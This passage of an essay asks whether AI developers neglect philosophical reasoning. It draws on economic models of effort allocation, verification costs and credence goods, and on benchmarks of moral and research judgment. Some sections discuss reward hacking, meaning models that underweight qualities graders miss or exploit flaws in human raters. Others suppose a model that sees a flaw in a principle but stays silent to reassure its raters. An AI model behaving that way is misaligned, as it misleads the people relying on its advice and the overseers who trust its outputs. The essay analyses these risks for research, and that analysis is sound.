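| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 47% |
| −0.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 44% |

When g is 0.5, doubling the payment for coding reduces the work on philosophy to zero, even though the developer cares about philosophy as much as before. To keep the work on philosophy, y, at 0.67 while the payment for coding, a, rises from 1 to 1.5, the developer's own concern for philosophy would have to rise from 1 to 1.25. When g is −0.5, raising the payment for coding increases the work on philosophy. So the sign of g determines whether demand for coding reduces or increases the work on philosophy.

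In practice, g reflects the net effect of competition between skills for resources and any help one skill gives the other. Altman attributed GPT-5.2's clumsy prose to OpenAI's limited bandwidth, which suggests that competition outweighed any help in that case, at least in the short run. Experiments on transfer can measure the help but not the competition, so even a clear finding that practice at coding makes models somewhat better at philosophy would not prove that g is negative.

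### Neglect and lag

Philosophy's share of effort falls in all three parts of the table, including the part where philosophy benefits, because the payment for coding rises and the developer's interest in philosophy doesn't. A developer can therefore do more philosophical work every year while philosophy falls further behind coding.

Growth can have the same effect even when the two kinds of work compete. Suppose g is 0.5 and the payment for coding rises from 1 to 1.5, but the developer also raises a lot of money, hires widely and can do any mixture of work at a quarter of the former cost. The lower cost divides the bracket in the formula by four, so both kinds of effort are four times what they would be with the higher payment alone. Effort on philosophy rises to 1.33, twice the original 0.67, but its share drops from 50% to 20%.

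Philosophy is neglected in absolute terms if developers put little or no effort into it, or less than they used to. It lags in relative terms if it improves more slowly than coding, mathematics and science. The claim that AI developers ignore philosophy is usually an absolute one, but the neglect argument depends only on the relative claim. The steady rise in scores on Cooper and colleagues' conceptual reasoning tests is evidence against absolute neglect, but it doesn't show that philosophy is keeping up with the other fields.

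Some harms depend on how good models are at an unmeasured skill, and others on how far that skill lags behind measured ones. A hospital ethics board needs advice above a certain standard, and it is no worse off if the same model is even better at programming. Dai fears that technology will advance faster than the wisdom to handle it, which could happen even if models' philosophical reasoning improved every year.

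The model also describes effort, not results. If developers can't tell good philosophical training from bad, a unit of effort on philosophy will probably improve an AI system less than a unit on coding. Philosophy could then lag even if developers divided their effort equally between the two.

### The same problem inside training

The argument about teachers applies again when a developer trains a model. The developer now plays the school, the grader is the test, and the model is the teacher. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove under a few general assumptions that a trained model will put too little effort into any quality of an answer that the grader doesn't cover. They represent the model's behaviour as if it gave each quality a weight:

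weight of a graded quality = λ·r + (1 − λ)·w

weight of an ungraded quality = (1 − λ)·w

Here w is the quality's true value to the developer, r is the reward the grader gives for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the model's behaviour follows the score rather than the developer's real aim.

Suppose the grader rewards an answer about the pig experiment for describing the main moral theories, but can't tell whether the answer tests the board's own principle for hidden consequences. The developer values both qualities at 1, the reward for the graded quality is also 1, and λ is 0.6. The graded quality then has a weight of 1 and the ungraded quality a weight of 0.4. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the model spends 86% of its effort describing theories and 14% testing the principle, while the developer would want an even split.

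Wang and Huang call this result an equilibrium that developers can't simply patch, but their main proof assumes that qualities compete for effort. It fixes the model's total effort and lets each quality depend only on the effort spent on it. Under these assumptions, practice at describing theories can't make the model better at testing principles, so the proof can't show whether it does in real training.

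Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, do allow one training activity to improve several skills. They take the point of view of a benchmark's designer, who knows that developers will train towards whatever the benchmark rewards. For a single skill, their formula is:

best weight = value to society × improvability ÷ (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

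Improvability is how much a skill responds to a given amount of spending. Noise is how unpredictably spending raises the score, and risk aversion is how much the developer dislikes that unpredictability. Suppose a designer values coding and philosophy equally, and both have an improvability of 1. If risk aversion times noise is 0.1 for coding and 4 for philosophy, coding gets a weight of 0.91 and philosophy 0.2. Philosophy gets less than a quarter of coding's weight, even though the designer values both equally, because a cautious developer won't invest much in a score that moves at random. Making philosophy scores less noisy would help philosophy more than giving it more weight.

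Using a family of open models with four billion weights, Haupt and colleagues also estimated that improving performance by 10% would cost about $4,200 for a multiple-choice question about Plato's theory of forms and the same for a question about ratios. This is only one pair of questions, but it suggests that philosophy isn't especially expensive to teach when there is an answer key. Their models were several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, and they couldn't tell in which direction this biases their results.

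### The cost of checking

Whether people can measure a piece of work often depends on how much they are willing to spend. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA, builds a model around this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do many kinds of task with broad autonomy. According to Murray's summary in *Seeing real value from AI*, the paper argues that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge.

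Every task in their model has two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result is:

cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

The delay matters because whoever approves the work is responsible for it until any error comes to light. Experienced experts can often foresee problems, which lowers the cost of checking, but they also charge more. Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and check the result when checking costs less than they have budgeted for it.

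Catalini, Hui and Wu define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply enough minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. The share of tasks that AI can do but people can't afford to check may be larger than the gap. If AI can't yet do a quarter of the checkable tasks, only 30% of all tasks are both checkable and within AI's abilities, so that share is 40%.

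The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples here are illustrations in keeping with the model:

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Low | Affordable | Fixing a bug in software that has good tests |
| Runaway risk zone | Low | Too high | Advising an ethics board about experiments on pigs |
| Artisan zone | High | Affordable | Repairing a leaking pipe |
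| Pure tacit zone | High | Too high | Devising a new moral theory |

Philosophical advice belongs in the runaway risk zone because an answer costs a fraction of a cent to produce, while two philosophers could spend an hour evaluating it and still disagree about whether it is good. Companies and users will replace a human adviser once the AI's advice seems good enough, and many people already ask chatbots for personal advice. The task therefore belongs in this zone even if AI can't yet give excellent philosophical advice at any price, which would otherwise put it in the pure tacit zone. Some parts of the task are in the safe zone, such as checking that a model gives the same verdict whoever is asking.

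The formula puts philosophical advice in the right zone for a slightly wrong reason. It treats philosophy as a case of very slow feedback, like a bet on a start-up that takes ten years to pay off. With a start-up, everyone agrees on what failure would look like and only has to wait. But the board members may never agree on what would count as an error in the case of the pigs, so more time or money would not settle the matter.

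Economists have often described new technology as biased towards skill, meaning that it raises the pay of educated workers relative to others. Catalini, Hui and Wu instead expect AI to be biased towards the measurable, so that a well-paid specialist whose results appear in data would be easier to replace than a less educated worker whose results don't. The neglect argument similarly implies that AI will master measurable skills first. There is some hope for philosophy in the theory's prediction that judgment will become more valuable as measurable work becomes cheap. But a higher price will encourage developers to supply good judgment only if buyers can recognise it.

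### Why companies would deploy advice they haven't checked

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that a company can act rationally in its own interest by using AI whose work it can't afford to verify. Suppose a hospital replaces an outside ethics adviser with an AI model and saves $100 per question. A philosopher would charge $150 to check each answer. One answer in twenty is badly wrong and does $4,000 of harm. Most of that harm falls on patients and animals, and the hospital bears only a tenth of it.

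With checking, the hospital loses $50 per question, so it would rather keep the human adviser. Without checking, it saves $100 and bears only $20 of the average $200 in harm, so it gains $80 while everyone together is $100 worse off. The hospital would stop if it had to bear all of the harm, which is why Catalini, Hui and Wu emphasize legal liability. Competition adds to the pressure to skip checking, since a hospital that pays for it has higher costs than one that doesn't.

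The same reasoning applies to the developer that sells the model. The harm to the pigs reduces neither its sales nor its benchmark scores, so it isn't part of a, the market's payment. It can influence the developer only through b, the developer's own concern. Catalini warns that having another AI system check the advice, a tempting solution that Murray describes, creates a false sense of confidence if the two systems share assumptions. Two models trained on the same philosophical writing very likely would.

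### How far to trust the models

Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about employers and workers, and Catalini, Hui and Wu didn't estimate their costs from any AI developer's records. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 447* that the paper on AGI was full of fun ideas. He suspected that AI had written some of it, though he acknowledged that there was no way to know, and thought that its economic theory seemed to be there more "for the performance of theory" than to support the argument. The equations don't add much evidence. The gap widens in the model largely because computing power can grow without limit while human experience can't. If checking open-ended work became much cheaper, the same equations would show the gap shrinking.

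Another weakness of the two-skill model is that it reduces everything a developer wants besides money to one fixed number, b. Anthropic trained Claude on conversations about ethical dilemmas although no customer had obviously asked for it, so b is not zero for Anthropic. But b may change as the payment for coding rises, because commercial success could give a company's founders the freedom to pursue what they care about or bring in shareholders who care about something else.

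Estimating g for a real developer would require records of how it divided its staff and computing power between projects before and after a jump in demand for coding. Developers have such records but treat them as trade secrets.

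## Whether training on checkable tasks also improves philosophical reasoning

The sign of g depends partly on how much coding and philosophy compete for a developer's resources, which staffing records would show. It also depends on transfer, meaning how much practice at coding makes a model better at philosophy, which those records wouldn't show.

Suppose a developer copies a model, trains the copy on thousands of coding tasks, and tests both versions on coding and on arguments about the moral standing of animals. The copy scores 20 points higher than the original on coding and 5 points higher on the arguments, though its extra training included no such arguments.

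transfer ratio = gain on the unpractised skill ÷ gain on the practised skill = 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25

The ratio is only a rough guide, because points on two different tests aren't directly comparable. Even so, only a ratio close to 1 would refute the neglect argument's forecast that philosophy will lag, since a ratio of 0.25 is a lag. Weak transfer could still be enough for the hospital ethics board if coding practice eventually raised a model's advice to the standard the board needs. The ratio could also be negative, for instance if training on answer keys leads a model to guess confidently and it then does the same on ethical questions.

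### Why philosophy might improve along with everything else

The most intuitive argument for strong transfer is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more children, and as Bentham's Bulldog points out, answering Newcomb's problem correctly didn't help anyone do that. People can still reason about the problem, apparently because selection produced a general reasoning ability that also works on philosophy. AI developers are at least trying to build systems that think clearly about important subjects, so their goal is closer to philosophy than what evolution selected for.

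The analogy assumes that people have some philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog offers simple examples, such as the belief that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, already looking old. No observation could rule out such a beginning, but almost everyone is right to reject the idea. Philosophers have also made some progress on harder questions. Few now accept logical positivism, the view that a statement is meaningless unless it is true by definition or observation could test it. Few accept average utilitarianism either. It ranks outcomes by average welfare, so it implies that adding people with terrible lives is an improvement if everyone else's lives are even worse.

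A sceptic can reply that some of this knowledge is knowledge of ourselves. If moral facts are facts about what people would value after careful reflection, we would expect people to have some insight into them that an AI might lack. Bentham's Bulldog answers that questions about God or the nature of time can't depend on human attitudes, and that if moral questions do, an AI could answer them by studying those attitudes.

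Carlsmith draws a more worrying conclusion from the same possibility. He expects any intelligent species to converge on similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, because the technology either is safe or isn't. But if the way humans extend their ethics to new cases is peculiar to humans, learning mathematics or science won't push a model towards it. Teaching a model ethics would then be more like raising a child in a culture than like teaching the child physics.

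Both views could be right, because models learn first from pretraining and then from reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining on human writing gives a model human intuitions, and current models do agree that pointless agony is bad. The neglect argument mainly concerns RL, and on Carlsmith's account of ethics, more coding practice would add little to those intuitions.

Bentham's Bulldog is cautious about the evolutionary argument too, and considers it an open question whether general superintelligence would bring exceptional philosophical ability. Reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent with each other. A model that starts from the idea that only rational beings matter can reason flawlessly to the conclusion that pigs don't count, and better logic would not change that conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds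 the right answers to important moral questions.

If Williamson is right that philosophy is one science among others, it would be less surprising for training on checkable tasks to improve philosophical reasoning. He holds that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other, so theoretical physics may have more in common with analytic philosophy than with experimental physics. He argues mostly against proposed differences, such as the idea that philosophers study words or concepts while scientists study the world, saying that each is slight or misdescribes one of the two fields.

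Even if Williamson is right that philosophy is a science, we can't infer from this how fast AI will improve at it. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, while a trial of a kidney drug takes years, so AI could improve much faster at mathematics than at kidney medicine. His view matters more for what it implies about skills. If philosophers mostly find counterexamples, trace the consequences of assumptions and compare rival explanations, then a model that practises these things in mathematics is also practising philosophy.

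Carlsmith similarly suggests that a lot of philosophy extends clear thinking in general, along with habits that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simple theories. He thinks philosophy draws on abilities that include logic, legal analysis, a good forecaster's calibration and a good novelist's sensitivity to language. Developers can grade proofs and forecasts easily, but not novels, so training on checkable tasks would cover only some of these abilities.

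Carlsmith's main reason for expecting philosophical capability by default is that a system better than people at everything is, by definition, better at philosophy. This is true, but it leaves out the order in which systems acquire skills, the subject of the neglect argument. He accepts that timing matters, because people will want philosophical help from systems well short of superintelligence.

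Carlsmith considers it harder to get an AI to use its ability to reason well about philosophy than to give it that ability, and transfer from coding offers little help with the harder problem. If raters have always preferred answers that reassure an ethics board about its principle, a model may be able to see the flaw in that principle and still not mention it.

### Two plans that rely on transfer

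Carl Shulman's plan, which Bentham's Bulldog calls arguably the most promising one, is to test AI systems with different habits of reasoning on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Developers would then trust the most successful habits on philosophical questions too. The systems might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions and how they trade simplicity against fit with the evidence. Developers could consult a mixture of the best few systems instead of only the top one.

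Suppose the winner succeeded because it strongly prefers simple theories. Asked about the pig experiment, it would conclude that equal suffering matters equally in every species, because no simpler principle fits. A runner-up that gives more weight to intuitions about cases would conclude that human suffering matters more. The contest showed that simple theories predict the physical world well, but it did not test whether morality is simple, which is what the two systems disagree about. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that ethics may depend on starting from the right intuitions, but hopes that advanced AI would at least lack common human biases, such as caring too little about large numbers of victims because they are hard to picture.

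Forecasting scores may also give no reason to prefer one philosophical answer over another, for example if ten systems forecast equally well but split five to five on the question about pigs.

The other plan is the grading ladder, in which philosophers grade one generation of models and those models grade the next, so the ability to recognise good philosophy has to carry over. To guard against mistakes, Bentham's Bulldog proposes running several ladders and trusting only the conclusions they all reach. This would catch errors peculiar to one ladder but not errors they all share, which are likely if every ladder starts from models trained on the same books.

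Small losses also compound. Suppose each generation passes on 95% of its predecessor's good judgment, and no generation recovers what an earlier one lost. After ten generations, about 60% would be left, compared with about 90% if each generation passed on 99%.

People who doubt that training on checkable tasks improves philosophical reasoning sometimes compare philosophy to chess, where deciding whether a move is the best one is as hard as finding the best move. An argument is only as good as the replies to every objection against it, and those replies face objections of their own. Chess players can still find out who is better because games end in checkmate, but philosophical debates have no ending that both sides accept, so a grader has to judge an argument while objections to it are still unresolved.

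### Dai's doubts

Dai's reply to Williamson concerns how well people understand their own methods. Mathematicians can write down the axioms from which nearly all of their proofs follow. For science there is Solomonoff induction, an idealised recipe for learning from observations. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts the data, and gives shorter programs more weight at the start:

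starting weight of a hypothesis = 2^(−length of its program in bits)

Solomonoff induction gives a fairly exact account of ideal learning from evidence, though no computer could run it in full. It treats hypotheses as programs and gives shorter ones more weight, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts with 32 times the weight of a 15-bit one. Programs that predict wrongly are discarded as observations arrive. Philosophy has no equivalent, and nobody can write down how much a strong intuition about pigs should count against a simple principle that contradicts it. Dai therefore finds it suspicious to assume that the same AI methods will work equally well for science and philosophy, when the human methods look so different and people understand only the scientific ones.

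The lack of an explicit theory of philosophical method makes it harder to check a model's philosophical reasoning, but it is less of an obstacle to learning. Scientists made discoveries for centuries before Ray Solomonoff published his theory of inductive inference in the 1960s, and models learned to write passable sonnets without a theory of poetry. A model might likewise pick up philosophical method as people do, without anyone stating it. But if it learned a subtly wrong method, nobody would have a standard to compare it with.

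Replying to Carlsmith's more hopeful essay in a comment, Dai argued that developers would have to rely on human examples and grades, which are slow and expensive, and that they would have nothing more trustworthy to check the grades against. A highly capable model under training would find whatever flaws the human graders have. Dai adds that a model may seem philosophically competent while lacking important parts of the skill.

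Human philosophy is a questionable source for models to learn from, because philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, even within one tradition. Dai finds it unacceptable either to train a model in the developer's favourite tradition, which imposes that tradition on everyone else, or to try to reproduce the whole range of human disagreement.

Dai worries most that if AI systems turn out to be better than people at most things but worse at philosophy, it may be too late to stop and fix the problem. Dai later noticed one narrow way out, in which the AI systems themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why this is dangerous. But Dai expects them to lack that insight by default too.

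### Mathematics scores and moral reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, gave early evidence on whether such training transfers to other tasks. OpenAI used RL to train o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model, solved 12%. o1 also did much better than GPT-4o on calculus and chemistry, but it gained much less on English exams, where free-response essays make up more than half the mark. People who compared answers from an early version with GPT-4o's preferred the new model for programming and data analysis but not for personal writing.

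The neglect argument predicts this pattern, but the results are more than two years old, and preferences about personal writing have little to do with the quality of an argument.

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) tested moral reasoning more directly, using 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show affection, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending reporting rules. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. Each criterion had a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful), and a second expert reviewed every rubric.

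A model judge then applied 500 of the rubrics to the reasoning that models write before they answer. Because a dilemma can have more than one defensible answer, Chiu and colleagues checked whether the rubrics favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one choice and another group did the same for the other. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference easily explained by chance.

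One study scored 14 models' reasoning against a set of criteria and compared the scores with the same models' results on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user votes. The correlations ran from −0.245 to 0.216, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was known for its mathematics and programming, met 27% of the logical criteria. In one case it missed that students who rely on an AI chess tutor could think less for themselves and play worse in their next tournament.

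This evidence against transfer is weaker than it seems. With only 14 models, the measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67. The scores also depend on how much a model writes down. In several model families the smallest model did best, probably because small models spell out steps that larger ones skip. Most of the largest models moved ahead once Chiu and colleagues corrected for length. Companies such as OpenAI usually publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, so part of the score may reflect the summary rather than the reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-scores the original answers with revised human rubrics and with rubrics written by models, to test whether existing evaluations are sensitive enough to detect the moral reasoning that models already do.

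A correlation across models is also a poor substitute for a training experiment. Companies differ in many ways besides how much mathematics they train on, and one company's extra work on ethics could hide the effect of mathematics training.

### Rating philosophical arguments

Conceptual reasoning tests from Redwood Research suggest that training on checkable tasks does improve philosophical reasoning. Cooper and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of their decision theory questions correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. These questions have agreed answers and resemble mathematics, so transfer should be strongest there. On LMCA, which measures how closely a model's ratings of arguments match an expert's, they loosely estimate that models will approach the ceiling by about August 2027. Scores were already rising before developers had the index as a target, so the gains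 probably came from training aimed at other things.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 on an earlier version of the argument dataset. Scores rose with a model's general capability, but letting a model reason at length before rating an argument usually didn't help. Since RL on checkable tasks mainly teaches long reasoning, the gains may have come mostly from better pretraining. The comparison isn't decisive, because a model that skips the reasoning step has still been through the same training.

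One example shows how philosophical reasoning can go wrong. A short text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The problem is the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

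Three experts gave the bad objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 wrote a tidy analysis under separate headings, noted that the premise describes a belief, and then rated the objection's strength at 0.9. Someone skimming the analysis would probably have found it careful, but the model didn't use the relevant fact it had noted, which is close to the superficial competence that Dai describes. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues found that showing a model worked examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes, so it already had part of the ability.

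### Choosing experiments and choosing proposals

Research judgment allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can test some of it against results and some only against other people's opinions. AI companies also badly want models to have it, so it should be among the first kinds of open-ended judgment to improve.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can recognise a promising proposal for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that no one has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing disagreements with a partner. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would choose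 the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

Even Fable 5's 60% could be luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would get 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the luckiest of 19 independent guessers would typically get close to 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which makes pure luck less likely. Of the five models that Baig and colleagues gave more room to reason, only Fable 5 improved both at choosing between two proposals and at scoring them one at a time.

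The models' mistakes suggest that ordinary training may sometimes make judgment worse. The human researchers and the models both had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, and a model with that habit could easily mistake a relevant proposal for a good one. Showing the two proposals in the opposite order also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

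A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the experts and the models, because the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. These limits may explain some of the low scores, but they don't clearly explain why experts scored 77% while most models scored at chance.

Models look far better when the world marks their choices. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and people eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. The model or person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt on each became the standard:

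compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, while the experts' runs cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

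Claude Opus 5, which led the conceptual reasoning index in August, took part in both tests. It was statistically no better than a coin flip at choosing between safety proposals. On the four research problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn report its score separately, it was about as efficient as the best experts, with a multiplier of 1.12. So one model can be good at rating philosophical arguments and running experiments but poor at picking proposals, which is hard to explain if all three depend on the same general ability to judge.

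The contrast most likely arises because an experiment eventually returns a score. In TasteVal, a model that follows a bad hunch uses up a few hours of chip time, then sees its score and tries something else. In TASTE, it chooses once and never learns whether it chose well. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made their problems easy to verify, with scoring that usually took less than ten minutes, and they also tested the models without the score. On the four problems, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 without the score, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both fell by roughly half, but with so few problems the drop could be chance, and the experts never had to work without the score.

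Removing the score halved the models' efficiency. In almost every run, both models built their own test sets, and Opus 5 often guessed well enough what the hidden test contained. This is a kind of transfer, because a model that has learned to work with a score can make a substitute when it has none. The substitute worked because there was a real score for it to approximate. A model could write its own test for an essay on pigs, but the test would only contain what the model already believed about good essays.

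The models also won mostly by refining known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 submissions, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human submissions had none either, so this doesn't prove that models are less original than people. But the researchers with the best human attempts were better at deciding what a result meant. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

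*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar weakness earlier in the research process. It compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers that researchers in four areas of AI published in 2026. The agents could find the general directions a field was taking, but were much worse at turning a direction into the specific approaches that people went on to pursue.

### Experts can agree and be wrong

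Most of these tests use experts' opinions as the standard for a model's answers, and experts can share a mistake. Around 1930, the philosophers of the Vienna Circle agreed that claims about God or ultimate reality were meaningless. If a developer had used their ratings of arguments as the standard, a model would have scored highest by sharing their logical positivism. Nobody knows which of today's philosophical opinions will look as mistaken in a century, and a model that reasoned better than its raters would lose points where it correctly disagreed with them.

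TASTE gives some idea of how far such agreement can be trusted. Before discussion, researchers' preferences between proposals matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, and counting only judgments made with strong confidence, they matched 68% of the time. The colleagues had been in a different pair, so the rise can't be mere deference to a discussion partner. Even so, someone could find out which proposal would lead to useful research by carrying out both, and philosophers have no comparable way to check their judgments.

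TasteVal avoids this problem because its scores come from experiments, but for the same reason it has little to do with philosophy. Its tasks cover the part of research where feedback arrives within hours.

A direct test of transfer would resemble the experiment with the copied model. A developer would train one copy on coding and mathematics, leave another alone, and have philosophers choose between the two copies' essays without knowing which was which. Suppose the trained copy writes the better essay in 60% of pairs. With perfect judges, about 100 pairs would be enough to distinguish this from chance. If the judges picked the better essay only 68% of the time, they would prefer the trained copy in about 54% of pairs, and the developer would need nearly 800 pairs.

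## Whether buyers can recognise reliable philosophical reasoning

A developer might need expert judges to compare hundreds of pairs of essays to learn which of two models reasons better about philosophy, but a hospital ethics board sees only one answer to one question. If the board can't tell a reliable answer from one that only sounds reliable, it won't pay more for reliability, and a developer will earn nothing extra by supplying it.

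### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort products by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Shoes are search goods because people can try them on, and a restaurant meal is an experience good. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers can't judge even after using them. Their typical example was repair work. If a garage replaces a car's engine and the car runs again, the driver still doesn't know whether a small adjustment would have been enough.

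Buyers can go their whole lives without finding out that they misjudged a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of them than doctors and their families were. Doctors' families may be a little healthier than other people, but part of the gap is probably surgery that patients never learned was unnecessary.

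The same product can belong to different classes for different buyers. A code patch is a search good for a company that can test it thoroughly before accepting it, but an experience good for one that must wait to see whether its software breaks. A medical diagnosis is a credence good for most patients, though less so for patients who are doctors. A novel, however, is an experience good for nearly everyone.

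Advice on a moral dilemma is a credence good for almost everybody, probably including most philosophers. The driver with the new engine at least knows that the car runs. The father who asked whether to report his neighbour for neglecting a dog will learn whether the neighbour stops speaking to him, and perhaps what becomes of the dog, but not whether reporting was right, because a right decision can turn out badly.

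### How bad products drive out good ones

In 1970, George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the cars for sale are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. A buyer who can't tell the cars apart will offer at most the average value, $7,000, and at that price the owners of good cars won't sell. Buyers work out that only bad cars are left, so the price falls to $4,000 or less and no good cars are sold, even though buyers value them more than their owners do.

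Unlike someone selling a used car, an AI developer chooses how good its product will be, but it has a similar problem. If customers can't tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one, both sell for the same price, even though the reliable one costs more to make.

Akerlof's used-car buyers offer less because they know they can't judge the cars, but people who wrongly believe they can judge a chatbot's moral advice will not lower their offers. A market in bad advice could therefore grow quickly and leave its customers satisfied, and the problem would not show up in sales figures.

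Most markets for credence goods do work after a fashion, since people go on having their cars repaired. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set out conditions under which sellers have reason to be honest. Customers have to be alike, and it has to be much cheaper to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller. The customer also needs at least one of two protections:

- Verifiability means that the customer can check what the seller did, for instance by asking the mechanic for the replaced part. A garage can then win trust by posting prices that earn it the same profit on a small repair as on a large one, which leaves it no reason to recommend the wrong one.
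- Liability means that the seller answers for a repair that doesn't solve the problem. A garage can then charge one price for any repair, and will choose the cheapest that works.

Moral advice offers buyers little verifiability or liability. The father can read the answer, but he can't see whether the model looked for objections to its own view or only wrote as if it had. Liability is weak because someone would have to establish that the advice failed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observed that every earlier study of credence goods had assumed one protection or the other, so economists had built their theory around easier cases than moral advice.

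*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2009) tested the theory in an experiment with 936 participants. The theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough to protect buyers, but liability was crucial and verifiability made little difference. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. If AI advice works the same way, more competition between developers would lower its price without improving its quality.

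### A test for whether reliability pays

A seller's incentive to be reliable comes down to a comparison:

reliability pays if q × L > c

Being reliable makes financial sense for a seller only if qL > c, where q is the chance that someone notices a failure and traces it to the seller, L is what the seller then loses, and c is the extra cost of being reliable. If c is $10 million and L is $100 million, q has to exceed 10%.

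When a coding agent breaks a customer's build, so that the software no longer compiles, engineers notice within hours. They can trace the failure to the faulty patch in the log of changes, and the customer can switch to a rival's model the same day. With q close to 100%, it is worth spending $10 million to prevent such failures if the developer would otherwise lose more than about $10 million in business.

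Now suppose the ethics board approves the experiment on pigs because a model missed a flaw in the board's principle. There might be a 5% chance that anyone concludes the advice was bad, and then a 20% chance that they blame the model and not the board members who voted. That makes q 1%, so L would have to exceed $1 billion to justify the same $10 million.

In practice a developer rarely loses $100 million at once, because its losses are spread across many customers. Suppose its model gives a million bad answers to moral questions in a year, users notice 1% of them and trace them to the model, and each of those users cancels a $240 annual subscription. The developer loses $2.4 million, so spending $10 million on better answers wouldn't pay for itself. If the model also breaks 100,000 software builds, customers notice 95% of them, and each one they notice costs the developer $500 in lost business,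 those failures cost it $47.5 million. These figures are invented, but under most plausible ones the developer would have less financial reason to improve moral advice than coding, because bad advice is harder to notice and loses the developer less money when users do notice it.

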